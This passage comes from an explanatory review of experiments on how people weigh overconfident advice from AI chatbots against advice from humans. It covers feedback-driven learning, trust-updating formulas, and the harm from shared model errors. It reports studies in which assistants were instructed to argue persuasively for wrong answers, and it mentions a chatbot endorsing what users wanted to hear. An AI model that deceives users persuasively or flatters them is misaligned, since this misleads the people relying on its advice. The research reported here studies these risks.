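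But she can't tell from this whether his numbers are too high. If he subtracted 15 points from all of them, their order would stay the same, and so would his discrimination. To catch the exaggeration, she would have to count his mistakes. Twenty answers at 95% confidence should include one mistake, but his would include about four.

An adviser whose confidence is unrelated to whether he is right gives her no such reason to believe him. She may learn to ignore his confidence, and if she does the same with an algorithm, it doesn't matter which of them is exaggerating. This could be why the source mattered only when discrimination was high.

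It doesn't explain why people would believe the algorithm's inflated numbers more than the person's. Perhaps they expect human advisers to talk themselves up, but assume that an algorithm's confidence is calculated.

Chatbots may not yet be in the high-discrimination case, at least for their users. In the experiments by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues described earlier, the models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people could by reading the models' explanations. Developers could close that gap by training chatbots to sound surer when they are more likely to be right. If they did this without lowering the overall level of confidence, users would get better information, but they might also become more willing to believe an exaggerated "95% sure" from a chatbot than from a person.

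The effect of overconfidence also depended on how well participants judged their own answers. Those who could better tell their right answers from their wrong ones were more cautious about taking advice. Those who were better calibrated relied more on the adviser's stated confidence, which helped them if the adviser was much more confident when right than when wrong, but hurt them if the adviser was miscalibrated. Perhaps someone who is right 80% of the time when she feels 80% sure expects the same of others, in which case overconfidence is especially harmful to people who judge their own accuracy realistically.

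### Faulty advice that seems clever

In *Algorithm Credulity*, Chevrier, Corgnet and colleagues (2024) studied advice with a different flaw. They found that participants in a prediction task were more likely to follow the same deficient advice when it came from an algorithm than from a person, and that this credulity reduced expected earnings by 13%. Expected earnings are what a person's choices would pay on average, so the figure doesn't depend on luck.

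Their explanation is that unpredictable advice seems more credible when it comes from an algorithm. In a hypothetical example, someone has to predict the colours of balls drawn with replacement from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red and the rest are black. The best strategy is to predict red every time, which is right 70% of the time. An adviser who randomly says "red" 70% of the time and "black" 30% of the time is right only 58% of the time. The user would see this switching as guesswork if the adviser were a person, but might take it for a pattern too complicated to see if the adviser were an algorithm. A user who therefore followed the algorithm's advice would lose 12 percentage points of accuracy compared with always predicting red.

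Chevrier summarises the project similarly, saying that the more complex people think an algorithm is, the less critically they examine its advice and the more willing they become to follow its errors. The effect could be weaker for chatbots that explain their answers in plain language, since they may seem less mysterious than an algorithm that gives only a prediction. But few users could say how a chatbot arrived at its explanation.

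The advice in this experiment was bad, which doesn't make it overconfident. An adviser who is right 58% of the time and claims to be right 58% of the time is poor but perfectly calibrated. If people still believe he is right 75% of the time, their mistake falls under e in the model, because he hasn't exaggerated. The 13% therefore doesn't measure the harm from an AI's overconfidence.

If people already overrate algorithms whose advice they can't follow, any exaggeration adds to that error and so does more harm.

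People may also trust algorithms because they don't suspect them of having motives. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) describe a dilemma for human experts, whom people suspect of bias if they never change their advice and of not knowing much if they revise it. In their experiments, people were substantially more willing to follow the advice when an algorithm gave it. The researchers suggest that automated advice could help with controversial policies, where distrust leads people to reject sound advice. They also found that participants with their own information used it to filter out incorrect advice, so having that information did not make them worse off.

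### Telling people that an adviser is 90% accurate

Researchers can also test responsiveness by stating the same accuracy for both advisers. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some had to decide whether to sell it, and others had to report its value on an application for a small-business loan. After making a first estimate, each received a valuation from either an estate agent called Val Jones or an online valuation tool called eValEstate.

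Before seeing the valuation, about half the participants read that 90% of the adviser's assessments came within $5,000 of the sale price, and the rest read nothing about accuracy. The researchers supplied this track record, whereas stated confidence is an adviser's own claim about a particular answer. But a listener can use either to judge how likely the advice is to be right.

| Purpose of the valuation | Adviser | Weight of advice, no accuracy given | Weight of advice, 90% accuracy given |
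|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to sell | both combined | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Deciding whether to sell | algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Applying for a loan | human | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Applying for a loan | algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For people deciding whether to sell, the accuracy figure increased the weight of both advisers' advice by about the same amount. For people applying for a loan, it increased the weight of the human's advice by 0.21 and had no effect on the weight of the algorithm's. If an overconfident claim has the same effect, loan applicants would be more vulnerable to exaggeration from the estate agent than from the valuation tool, which is the opposite of what Chevrier and Massoni found.

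Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect to justify a figure to a lender scrutinise the adviser more closely, notice that 90% accuracy means some mistakes, and judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for mistakes. In support, they found that the accuracy figure made the estate agent seem more credible to loan applicants but had no significant effect on how credible the algorithm seemed.

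A simpler explanation is that loan applicants already assumed the algorithm was highly accurate, so they learned nothing new from the figure. They gave its advice a weight of 0.72 without being told anything about its record. Aghazadeh and colleagues think such a ceiling effect is less likely, but their experiment doesn't rule it out. If applicants had assumed 90% all along, they were exposed to harm before the algorithm made any claim. If people instead treat 90% as an admission of weakness, an algorithm that claimed 99% might sway them more. A pilot study provides slight evidence against that explanation, because advisers with stated accuracies of 90% and 99% got about the same weight.

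A follow-up experiment gives some support to the idea that people suspect humans of slanting their advice. In it, 101 people chose between the two advisers for the loan application. When told to aim for accuracy, 63% chose the estate agent, and when told to aim for objectivity, 54% chose the algorithm. Participants rated humans as more prone to bias and algorithms as more prone to error. Someone who thinks this way might take a person's "I'm 95% sure" as salesmanship but believe the same number from an algorithm.

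The main experiment is only moderately strong evidence. The accuracy figure's effect depended on the adviser and purpose, with a p-value of 0.02 on a one-tailed test, or about 0.05 on the usual two-tailed one. Participants also earned a flat dollar regardless of accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people rewarded for accuracy relied on AI advice less and overrode it more often, so the weights might have been lower if the main experiment had rewarded accuracy.

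The experiment also can't show whether anyone was harmed, because the advice was always 6% below the participant's own first estimate and so had no fixed accuracy. For the same house, a participant who first estimated $300,000 saw a valuation of $282,000, and one who first estimated $340,000 saw a valuation of $319,600. At most one of those valuations could have been within $5,000 of the right price.

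### Wrong advice to doctors and recruiters

Experiments with right and wrong answers come closer to measuring harm, though most leave out confidence. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues asked 265 doctors in the United States and Canada to diagnose eight chest X-rays each. Every X-ray came with advice prepared by human experts, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was wrong for two of the eight X-rays.

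Wrong advice greatly reduced the doctors' accuracy. Of the 138 radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine. Labelling the advice as coming from an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group's accuracy, even though radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. But each doctor received only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the sources.

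Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, found that it made little difference in a hiring task whether advice came from a person or an AI. Participants had 45 seconds to read each of 16 CVs and decide whether the applicant met the requirements for a job. Some received advice from a new colleague, some from newly installed AI software, and some received none. Both sources were right 75% of the time.

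| Participants | Correct decisions, no advice | Correct decisions, human advice | Correct decisions, AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students | 68.2% | 70.4% | 67.4% |
| 242 human-resources employees | 68.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |

Students did slightly better with the colleague's advice than with the AI's, but the difference was no longer significant once Cecil and colleagues controlled for factors such as experience and attitudes to AI. The employees showed no significant difference.

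Cecil and colleagues read the students' result as a slight tendency toward algorithm aversion, with people benefiting less from the AI's advice. But the students may have done worse with the AI mainly because they were less likely to reject its mistakes, which would be credulity rather than aversion. Converted from odds to percentages, the study's estimates imply that students who received wrong advice still decided correctly about 62% of the time if it came from the colleague and 55% if it came from the AI. With right advice, the gap was only about 2 points. The gap did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.195), so credulity is only a possible explanation.

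In an experiment by Bogert and colleagues, cited by Aghazadeh and colleagues, participants estimated the number of people in a photograph. They gave less weight to poor advice than to good advice, and the difference was larger when the advice came from an algorithm. The poor advice was double the true number, so it may often have looked wrong at a glance.

This result may differ from *Algorithm Credulity* because people penalize an algorithm for mistakes they can see but give it the benefit of the doubt when its advice is merely hard to understand. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two tasks. If it is right, overconfidence is closer to the second case, because a single "90% sure" looks the same whether or not the adviser's confidence is justified.

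### When following advice more does more harm

Even if people follow an overconfident algorithm more than an equally overconfident person, the algorithm doesn't necessarily harm them more. When someone drops her own answer for the adviser's, she loses only if hers was more likely to be right. For a yes-or-no question, the effect of following one adviser more often than another is

change in accuracy = share of questions on which she follows only the first × (adviser's accuracy − her own accuracy, both on those questions)

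In the model, whether the extra adoption of the AI's advice lowers or raises accuracy depends on how much people trust the human. Suppose both advisers are right 70% of the time, but people think the human is right 75% of the time and the AI 80%. The extra people who follow the AI are right 75% to 80% of the time on their own, so they would all have done better to ignore it. With f = 2, this lowers overall accuracy by 0.75 points. Now suppose the gap in trust is still 5 points, but people think the human is right 60% of the time and the AI 65%. The extra followers are right only 60% to 65% of the time on their own, so they all gain, and overall accuracy rises by 0.75 points. Extra adoption is therefore a reliable sign of extra harm only if people already trust the human at least as much as he deserves.

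The hiring experiments show that people can follow flawed advice more often without being worse off. Participants often accepted wrong advice, which Cecil and colleagues describe as over-reliance. Yet people working alone were right 68% of the time and the advice was right 75% of the time, so anyone who always copied it would have beaten the average in every group. If the AI label had made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, they would probably have repeated more of its mistakes but still been more accurate overall.

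*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit of this kind in a later experiment that used the same materials as Gaube and colleagues. Doctors were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. All the advice was correct, so accepting it more readily could only help. By contrast, the AI advice in the "I don't know" experiments was usually wrong, and it lowered people's accuracy.

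*Algorithm Credulity* reports not only whether people followed the advice but also how following it changed their expected earnings. That calculation is still missing for overconfidence. Chevrier and Massoni found that people followed the overconfident algorithm more in the high-discrimination case, but that is also where following an adviser is most likely to help.

Whether following an overconfident adviser helps people depends on which answers they accept. Suppose an adviser's answers are right 80% of the time when given with 95% confidence and 60% of the time when given with 75% confidence. A woman who would be right 70% of the time by herself would do better by accepting the 95% answers and worse by accepting the 75% answers.

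| What she does | Her accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 70% |
| Takes the stated confidence at face value and follows every answer | 70% |
| Subtracts 15 points and follows only the 95% answers | 75% |

If labelling the advice as an algorithm's leads her to accept more of it, her expected accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on each question where she switches to a 95% answer and falls by 10 points on each where she switches to a 75% answer. An experiment that measured only how often she followed the advice would show the same increase in both cases.

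## Whether people learn to discount an overconfident adviser

People can learn to discount an overconfident AI within a few dozen questions if they are told immediately whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, they mostly keep trusting it. None of the experiments below compares how quickly people learn to discount a person and an AI that are equally overconfident, but one suggests that people adjust their trust more in response to a chatbot's record than to a person's.

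### Fifty questions with feedback

Li and Steyvers tested whether people could learn to correct for an AI's stated confidence. In each of 50 rounds, their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw an AI's guess at the most common colour and its stated confidence, and judged whether the guess was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. After each judgment, they found out whether they were correct, and they earned one cent each time they were.

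The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In one group, its confidence averaged 50%, the same as its accuracy. In another, the AI typically stated 88% confidence when right and 50% when wrong, so it was nearly 20 points overconfident on average. Participants in that group did best if they believed only answers with more than about 75% confidence.

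| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Participants' accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Right on average | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Higher when wrong than when right | 42% | 69% |

The AI's overconfidence lowered participants' accuracy by 7 points at first but not at all by the end. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten, when they accepted 92% of its right answers. Experience therefore led people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, which the warning in the city experiment had failed to do.

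People found it much harder to learn that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the group that had to learn this, 44% of participants were still at most 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

The conditions were unusually good for learning. An ideal observer using the AI's confidence would have correctly judged 97% of its answers as right or wrong. Language models' confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones far less well. With a less informative adviser, people would probably take longer to learn what level of confidence to trust. Participants also had no opinion of their own to defend, and Li and Steyvers didn't test whether what participants learned lasted or carried over to other tasks.

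Stanciu and Fiser's experiment, described earlier, allows a rough comparison with human advisers. Participants saw the right answer in 120 rounds and still, on average, took the overconfident adviser's confidence at face value when betting. People might correct for an AI's exaggeration faster than for a person's, or the task may explain the difference, because these participants had to weigh two advisers against each other and the advisers' confidence was a less reliable guide.

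### How belief changes after each answer

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a short formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the participant's estimate of the chance that it is right, then

log[v/(1 − v)] = b + w × log[c/(1 − c)]

Here b is baseline trust and w is sensitivity to confidence. When the AI is 50% confident, the last term is zero, so only baseline trust matters. On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they thought a "50%" answer had a 65% chance of being right and a "90%" answer an 89% chance.

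After each round, the participant compares her estimate with the result, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then adjusts both numbers:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + α′ × (g − v) × log[c/(1 − c)]

The learning rates, α and α′, set how far one result moves her. Li and Steyvers estimated them separately for right and wrong answers.

A participant learns most from confident mistakes because they surprise her most. Suppose the overconfident AI says 90% and is wrong. She expected 0.89 and got 0, so her error is −0.89. Using the rates estimated for that group (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a wrong answer), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. She now gives the next "90%" answer an 82% chance of being right and the next "50%" answer a 55% chance. If the AI had been right instead, her belief in the next "90%" answer would have risen only from 89% to 92%.

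By the end, baseline trust in the overconfident AI had fallen to −1.9, but sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. Participants had learned to pay more attention to the AI's confidence rather than ignore it, and they needed it to be higher before they trusted an answer. At these values, a participant gives a "60%" answer a 32% chance of being right and an "80%" answer an 88% chance. The exaggeration no longer misleads her, so k in the earlier model has fallen, even though she responds more to differences in confidence between answers.

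This kind of learning could mislead people if the adviser changes. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a chatbot that gives 80% confidence where the old one gave 60%, with no gain in accuracy. A user who had learned how much to trust the old version would trust those answers too much until she had seen enough of the new version's mistakes. A friend's way of expressing confidence is less likely to change suddenly. Li and Steyvers kept the AI's behaviour constant, so they didn't test the effect of such a change.

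### Assistants that are always wrong

Outside the laboratory, people often don't find out whether a chatbot was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, shows how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to its size. They then discussed five of them in live text chats with an assistant built on GPT-4.5, and could change their answers.

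The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation | Assistant had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
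|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (123 people) | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second (128 people) | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third (420 people) | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one on which the participant felt unsure, and perhaps 40% would have switched by chance. In the third, it was one the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. (The third experiment's figures leave out people who saw only a one-line hint from the assistant. They switched less often, but also learned only with feedback.)

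With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference. People hadn't learned to avoid a bad assistant, but the third experiment doesn't show that they prefer one, because the gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

People without feedback caught some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But resisting an answer didn't make them warier of the assistant the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. In the second experiment, participants said afterwards that the always-right assistant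 had made fewer mistakes than the others, although they had followed all three equally.

These experiments varied the assistant's accuracy, not its stated confidence, so they are better evidence about prior trust error, e, than about k. Still, someone who can't tell that an assistant is always wrong is unlikely to notice that it is right only 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

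An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, because participants learned without feedback which advisers to trust. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 people make 500 judgments in the task with two boxes of dots described earlier. They got advice from four artificial advisers with women's voices, including the two already mentioned. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she said "I'm sure", while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong.

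Even participants who heard no tone gave more weight to accurate advisers and to advisers whose confidence tracked their accuracy. Hearing the tone made no significant difference to this weighting, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Pescetelli and Yeung think people learn how much to trust an adviser by comparing the advice with their own answers. Someone who is 80% sure that the left box holds more dots can put the chance that a disagreeing adviser is right at 20%. Over many rounds, better advisers agree with her more often, especially when she is sure.

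Agreement is a weak substitute for the right answer, however. If a person is right with probability p, an adviser is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, then on two-choice questions

rate of agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a woman answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and her adviser claims to be right 90% of the time but is also right only 70% of the time. If his claim were true, he would agree with her on 66% of questions, but he actually agrees on 58%. Unless she learns the right answers, she can detect his 20 points of overconfidence only from this 8-point shortfall in agreement. She would need about 150 questions for the shortfall to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, compared with about 20 if she knew the right answers. If she were only guessing, she would agree with every adviser half the time and learn nothing.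 The people who most need advice are therefore the least able to tell whether an adviser exaggerates.

Pescetelli and Yeung didn't test overconfidence in this sense, because all four advisers said "I'm sure" half the time. Participants learned how accurate each adviser was and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, but not whether its confidence was too high overall.

The contrast with Jones and colleagues also doesn't show that people judge human advisers more accurately than they judge chatbots. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants met each adviser 100 times, whereas Jones and colleagues' participants had only four conversations before the test. Jones and colleagues also had the assistant agree with participants exactly half the time in those conversations, so participants couldn't use how often it agreed with them as a clue, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants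 seem to have done.

Agreement misleads people when an adviser shares their mistakes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with another 46 people, some advisers agreed with participants often and others less often, regardless of accuracy. One adviser was right only 60% of the time and was slightly more likely to agree with a participant's wrong answers than with the right ones. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right. With feedback, accuracy had more effect on the ratings, but agreement still had some.

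This may make overconfidence harder to notice in a chatbot than in a friend. In the charity experiment, ChatGPT was much more likely than human advisers to endorse what people wanted to do. If chatbots also agree with users' factual mistakes, users who get no feedback may take the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### A chatbot and a person with the same record

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had 263 participants discuss five questions with either GPT-5 or another participant. They assigned both kinds of adviser an answer to argue for, and gave everyone feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

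The next table covers only conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant. The first row comes from participants whose adviser later had a mixed record.

| | Switched to chatbot's answer | Switched to person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 74% | 50% |
| Fifth conversation, adviser right half the time before | 55% | 45% |
| Fifth conversation, adviser always right before | 90% | 51% |

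Participants relied on the chatbot less after a mixed record and more after a perfect one, while their reliance on the person hardly changed. A mixed record cut the chatbot's lead over the person from 24 points to 10, so participants lowered their trust in the chatbot more, but they had also trusted it more at the start.

They may have done so because of what the chatbot wrote, not because it was a chatbot. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", although 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed what it was. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. When arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, compared with 5% for the chatbot. Someone who heard a bad argument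 for an answer that turned out to be right could reasonably think the adviser was lucky and give them little credit.

Of the participants who talked to a person, 53% thought they were talking to an AI. These participants switched about as often as those who thought they were talking to a person, which also suggests that content mattered more than source. This is only a hint, though, because participants weren't assigned their beliefs at random.

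### Penalties for mistakes

The idea that people forgive a machine less readily than a person comes mainly from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one of its five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how business students had done compared with their classmates. Before the main task, some saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions with the true results, some made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would decide a bonus of up to $10.

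People who had seen the model's predictions had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human predictions. This also happened in a study where the alternative was another participant's predictions, so people weren't only excusing their own mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

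Chatbots may avoid this penalty more easily than the statistical model did. A prediction of a student's exact rank is nearly always at least slightly wrong, and participants saw every error. But a user can't tell a chatbot's wrong "yes" from a right one without checking it.

The penalty can also do harm. The model predicted better than people did in all five studies, so those who abandoned it could expect to earn less. Similarly, someone who abandons an overconfident but accurate AI avoids the harm from its exaggeration but loses accurate advice.

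People also judge human advisers more harshly for being confident and wrong, at least when rating their credibility. In Sah and colleagues' first study, 184 people estimated body weights from ten photographs with advice, and learned the true weight after each of the first five. They gave advisers who had been confident and wrong an average credibility rating of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for advisers who had been unsure and wrong, but afterwards they followed the advice of both about equally.

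When feedback cost a lottery ticket in the second study, people who didn't buy the feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. Those who bought it gave both about 0.67. People chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed to begin with, but the pattern fits the other evidence that confidence most sways people who don't check the advice.

A person can avoid the penalty by showing confidence without stating it. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants compared a confident colleague or adviser with a cautious one, then learned how well each had performed. If the confident one had stated his confidence and performed badly, participants thought less of him than of the cautious one. If he had performed badly but shown confidence only through his manner, they still preferred him, unless his manner was clearly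 tied to a claim they could check. Tenney and colleagues call this plausible deniability, because someone who speaks loudly hasn't claimed to be 95% sure.

Users can check a chatbot's claim to be "95% sure" against its record, but a long, fluent explanation that only sounds certain gives them less to check. A friend talking face to face can convey confidence through both words and manner, such as a loud voice. How much people discount an overconfident adviser may therefore depend as much on how the adviser conveys confidence as on whether it is a person or a machine.

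Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that listeners have a reason to believe a speaker who sounds sure, because he accepts that he will lose something, such as his reputation, if he is wrong. A doctor who confidently gives a friend bad advice risks embarrassment and perhaps the friendship. A chatbot has nothing like this to lose, although its developer may lose customers. By this reasoning, people should give less weight to a chatbot's confidence than to a friend's. But participants in the city experiment responded strongly to an AI's confidence, so people may not think about what the adviser has to lose.

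Listeners also forgive a confident mistake if the speaker had good grounds for it. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) gives the example of a witness who confidently identifies the wrong passenger in a car because the passenger has an identical twin. In the paper's experiments, strong evidence restored trust in speakers who had been confident and wrong, and weak evidence damaged trust in speakers who had been confident and right. Users may find it harder to judge what a chatbot's answer was based on, so they could treat an understandable mistake and a baseless claim alike.

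The risk of a penalty doesn't seem to stop people from exaggerating. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) gave people a difficult mental task and told half of them they could earn money by convincing others they had done well. Those people became more confident about their performance, even in private. Their short account of the research, *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*, adds that higher confidence helped people persuade others. So an adviser with something to sell may sincerely believe his own exaggeration, and listeners can't count on him to correct it.

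### Advisers who are usually right

Experience can also overturn a person's initial preference for a human or an algorithm. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with a total of 1,351 participants. The first study collected advice from people with experience of the task. In the other four, participants repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds, with advice from those people and from an algorithm. Whichever source they favoured at first, participants came to prefer the adviser who recommended the option that did better most of the time. The effect depended on how easily they could identify that adviser.

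An option that does better most of the time can still be worse on average. Suppose one lottery pays nothing, and another pays £1 nine times in ten and loses £20 one time in ten. The second does better 90% of the time but loses an average of £1.10 per play. Someone learning from experience would come to trust an adviser who recommended it.

The same is true of overconfident advice about rare but serious harms. In the earlier example, a woman took a cold remedy that her adviser said was 97% likely to be safe, when the true figure was 90%. Taking it was a mistake because an unsafe remedy would do her so much harm, but it would turn out well nine times in ten. Even with reliable feedback on ten such answers, she would have a 35% chance of seeing no bad outcomes. In that case, a more cautious adviser who told her to go without each time would seem to have been wrong on all ten.

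### When people correct their trust in AI faster

A chatbot can start out more harmful than a friend and become less harmful if people lose trust in it faster. Suppose a user trusts a chatbot 5 points too much and a friend the right amount. Both give advice that is 10 points overconfident, and she takes it at face value (k = 1). With f = 2, she loses 0.0225 with the chatbot and 0.01 with the friend. If mistakes then lower her trust in the chatbot by 10 points and in the friend by 3, her losses fall to 0.0025 and 0.0049, so the friend now does more harm. If her trust in the chatbot keeps falling, she will start to reject good advice and her loss will rise again. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, where trust in the chatbot started higher and fell further.

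People are most likely to learn to discount an overconfident chatbot when they use the same one often and can quickly check its answers. A person who asks a chatbot for spreadsheet formulas may see 50 results in a week, as many as Li and Steyvers' participants saw. If she asks a friend who is a doctor for advice twice a year, she would need decades to gather as much evidence about him.

Without feedback, people may correct their trust in a person faster than their trust in an AI. In the fifth conversation of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human advisers who were right persuaded 65% of participants, and those who were wrong persuaded 33%. The chatbot persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. This suggests that people can often recognize a weak human argument without knowing the answer, while a chatbot argues almost as well for a false answer as for a true one. However,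 the difference between the human gap of 32 points and the chatbot gap of 15 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.27), and human advisers who know their subject would probably argue better than these did.

### Everyday questions that return feedback

Few everyday questions come with feedback as quick and clear as in these experiments. Some do, such as whether code runs or whether a museum is open on Mondays. But Jones and colleagues point out that people who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for the result. When a job application or a business decision fails, the advice may have had little to do with it. Many questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

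What people learn about an adviser's accuracy in the easy cases may not apply to the hard ones. A user who sees a chatbot get 50 spreadsheet formulas right has learned little about how often it is right about medicines, but may trust it more on both.

Feedback on health advice is often misleading. If the woman takes the cold remedy and feels fine, she will probably decide the advice was right, though her blood pressure could have risen without her noticing. If she follows advice not to take it, she will never find out whether it was safe. She could check either answer with a pharmacist, but Sah and colleagues' participants were least likely to pay for a check when their adviser sounded sure.

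## What changes when one model advises many people

A friend advises a handful of people, while a chatbot may give the same answer to millions. That difference would remain even if people gave the chatbot's advice as much weight as the friend's. Whether it makes the chatbot's overconfidence more harmful depends on how losses combine across people.

### When shared errors cost more

Suppose a thousand people take the same blood-pressure tablets and ask whether the same cold remedy is safe with them. It isn't, but each adviser has a 30% chance of saying it is. If each person asks a different friend, and the friends' mistakes are unrelated, usually between 270 and 330 people will get the wrong answer. If they all ask one chatbot, and it tells them all the same thing, there is a 30% chance that it misleads all thousand and a 70% chance that it misleads nobody. The average is 300 either way. As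 long as each wrong answer does the same harm however many others there are, one shared adviser does no more harm on average than a thousand separate ones with the same error rate.

The total number of wrong answers may be just as predictable with one chatbot. If the thousand people ask unrelated questions, and the chatbot's mistakes on them are unrelated too, it will also get about 300 wrong.

But harm can grow faster than the number of errors. Suppose everyone who takes the remedy falls ill, and the local clinic can treat 400 people. The friends' mistakes make about 300 people ill, so the clinic can treat them all. The chatbot's mistake would make 1,000 people ill and leave 600 untreated. That mistake has a 30% chance of happening, so the average number left untreated is 180.

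Errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a thousand users ask ten questions each, advisers who are right 70% of the time will give 3,000 wrong answers. If each user asks a different friend, each might get about three of them. A chatbot with the same accuracy could instead give all 3,000 to the 300 users with kidney disease and answer everyone else correctly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated something similar in hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% includes correct rejections as well as shared mistakes.

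### Three opinions or one

Checking answers with other people helps less when everyone makes the same errors. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This is a small case of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that the majority becomes more reliable as a group of independent, better-than-chance voters grows. If three people instead get the same answer from one model that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right only 70% of the time.

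Suppose the woman with the cold remedy asks her sister and a neighbour as well as the chatbot. All three say yes and claim to be 90% sure. She doesn't know that her sister and the neighbour also asked the chatbot. If she takes each 90% at face value and treats the three opinions as independent, she will put the odds at 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

| Situation | Chance the majority answer is right | What she believes | Overestimate |
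|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Three independent advisers, all agreeing | 93% | 99.9% | 7 points |
| Three independent advisers, split two to one | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Three people repeating one model's answer | 70% | 99.9% | 30 points |

Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time agree unanimously on only 37% of questions, but when they do agree, they are right 93% of the time, which justifies extra trust. The 93% comes from a formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026). Three people who repeat one model's answer always agree, so their agreement gives no further reason to trust the answer.

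With f = 2, the earlier formula for per-person loss gives her a loss of 0.089 with the shared model and an average of 0.027 with the independent advisers. Most of the loss with the shared model comes from counting one opinion three times. Even if everyone had honestly said "70% sure", she would have believed the answer was 93% likely to be right, and lost 0.052. Overconfidence adds 0.038 with the shared model and 0.027 with the independent advisers. It does about 40% more harm when the source is shared, although she defers to each person equally.

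The same thing could happen with the friend who is a doctor. If he asked the chatbot before answering, his agreement with it isn't a second opinion.

### Agreement taken as confirmation

People often fail to account for whether sources are independent. In four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus*, participants were as confident in a conclusion when its sources weren't independent as when they were.

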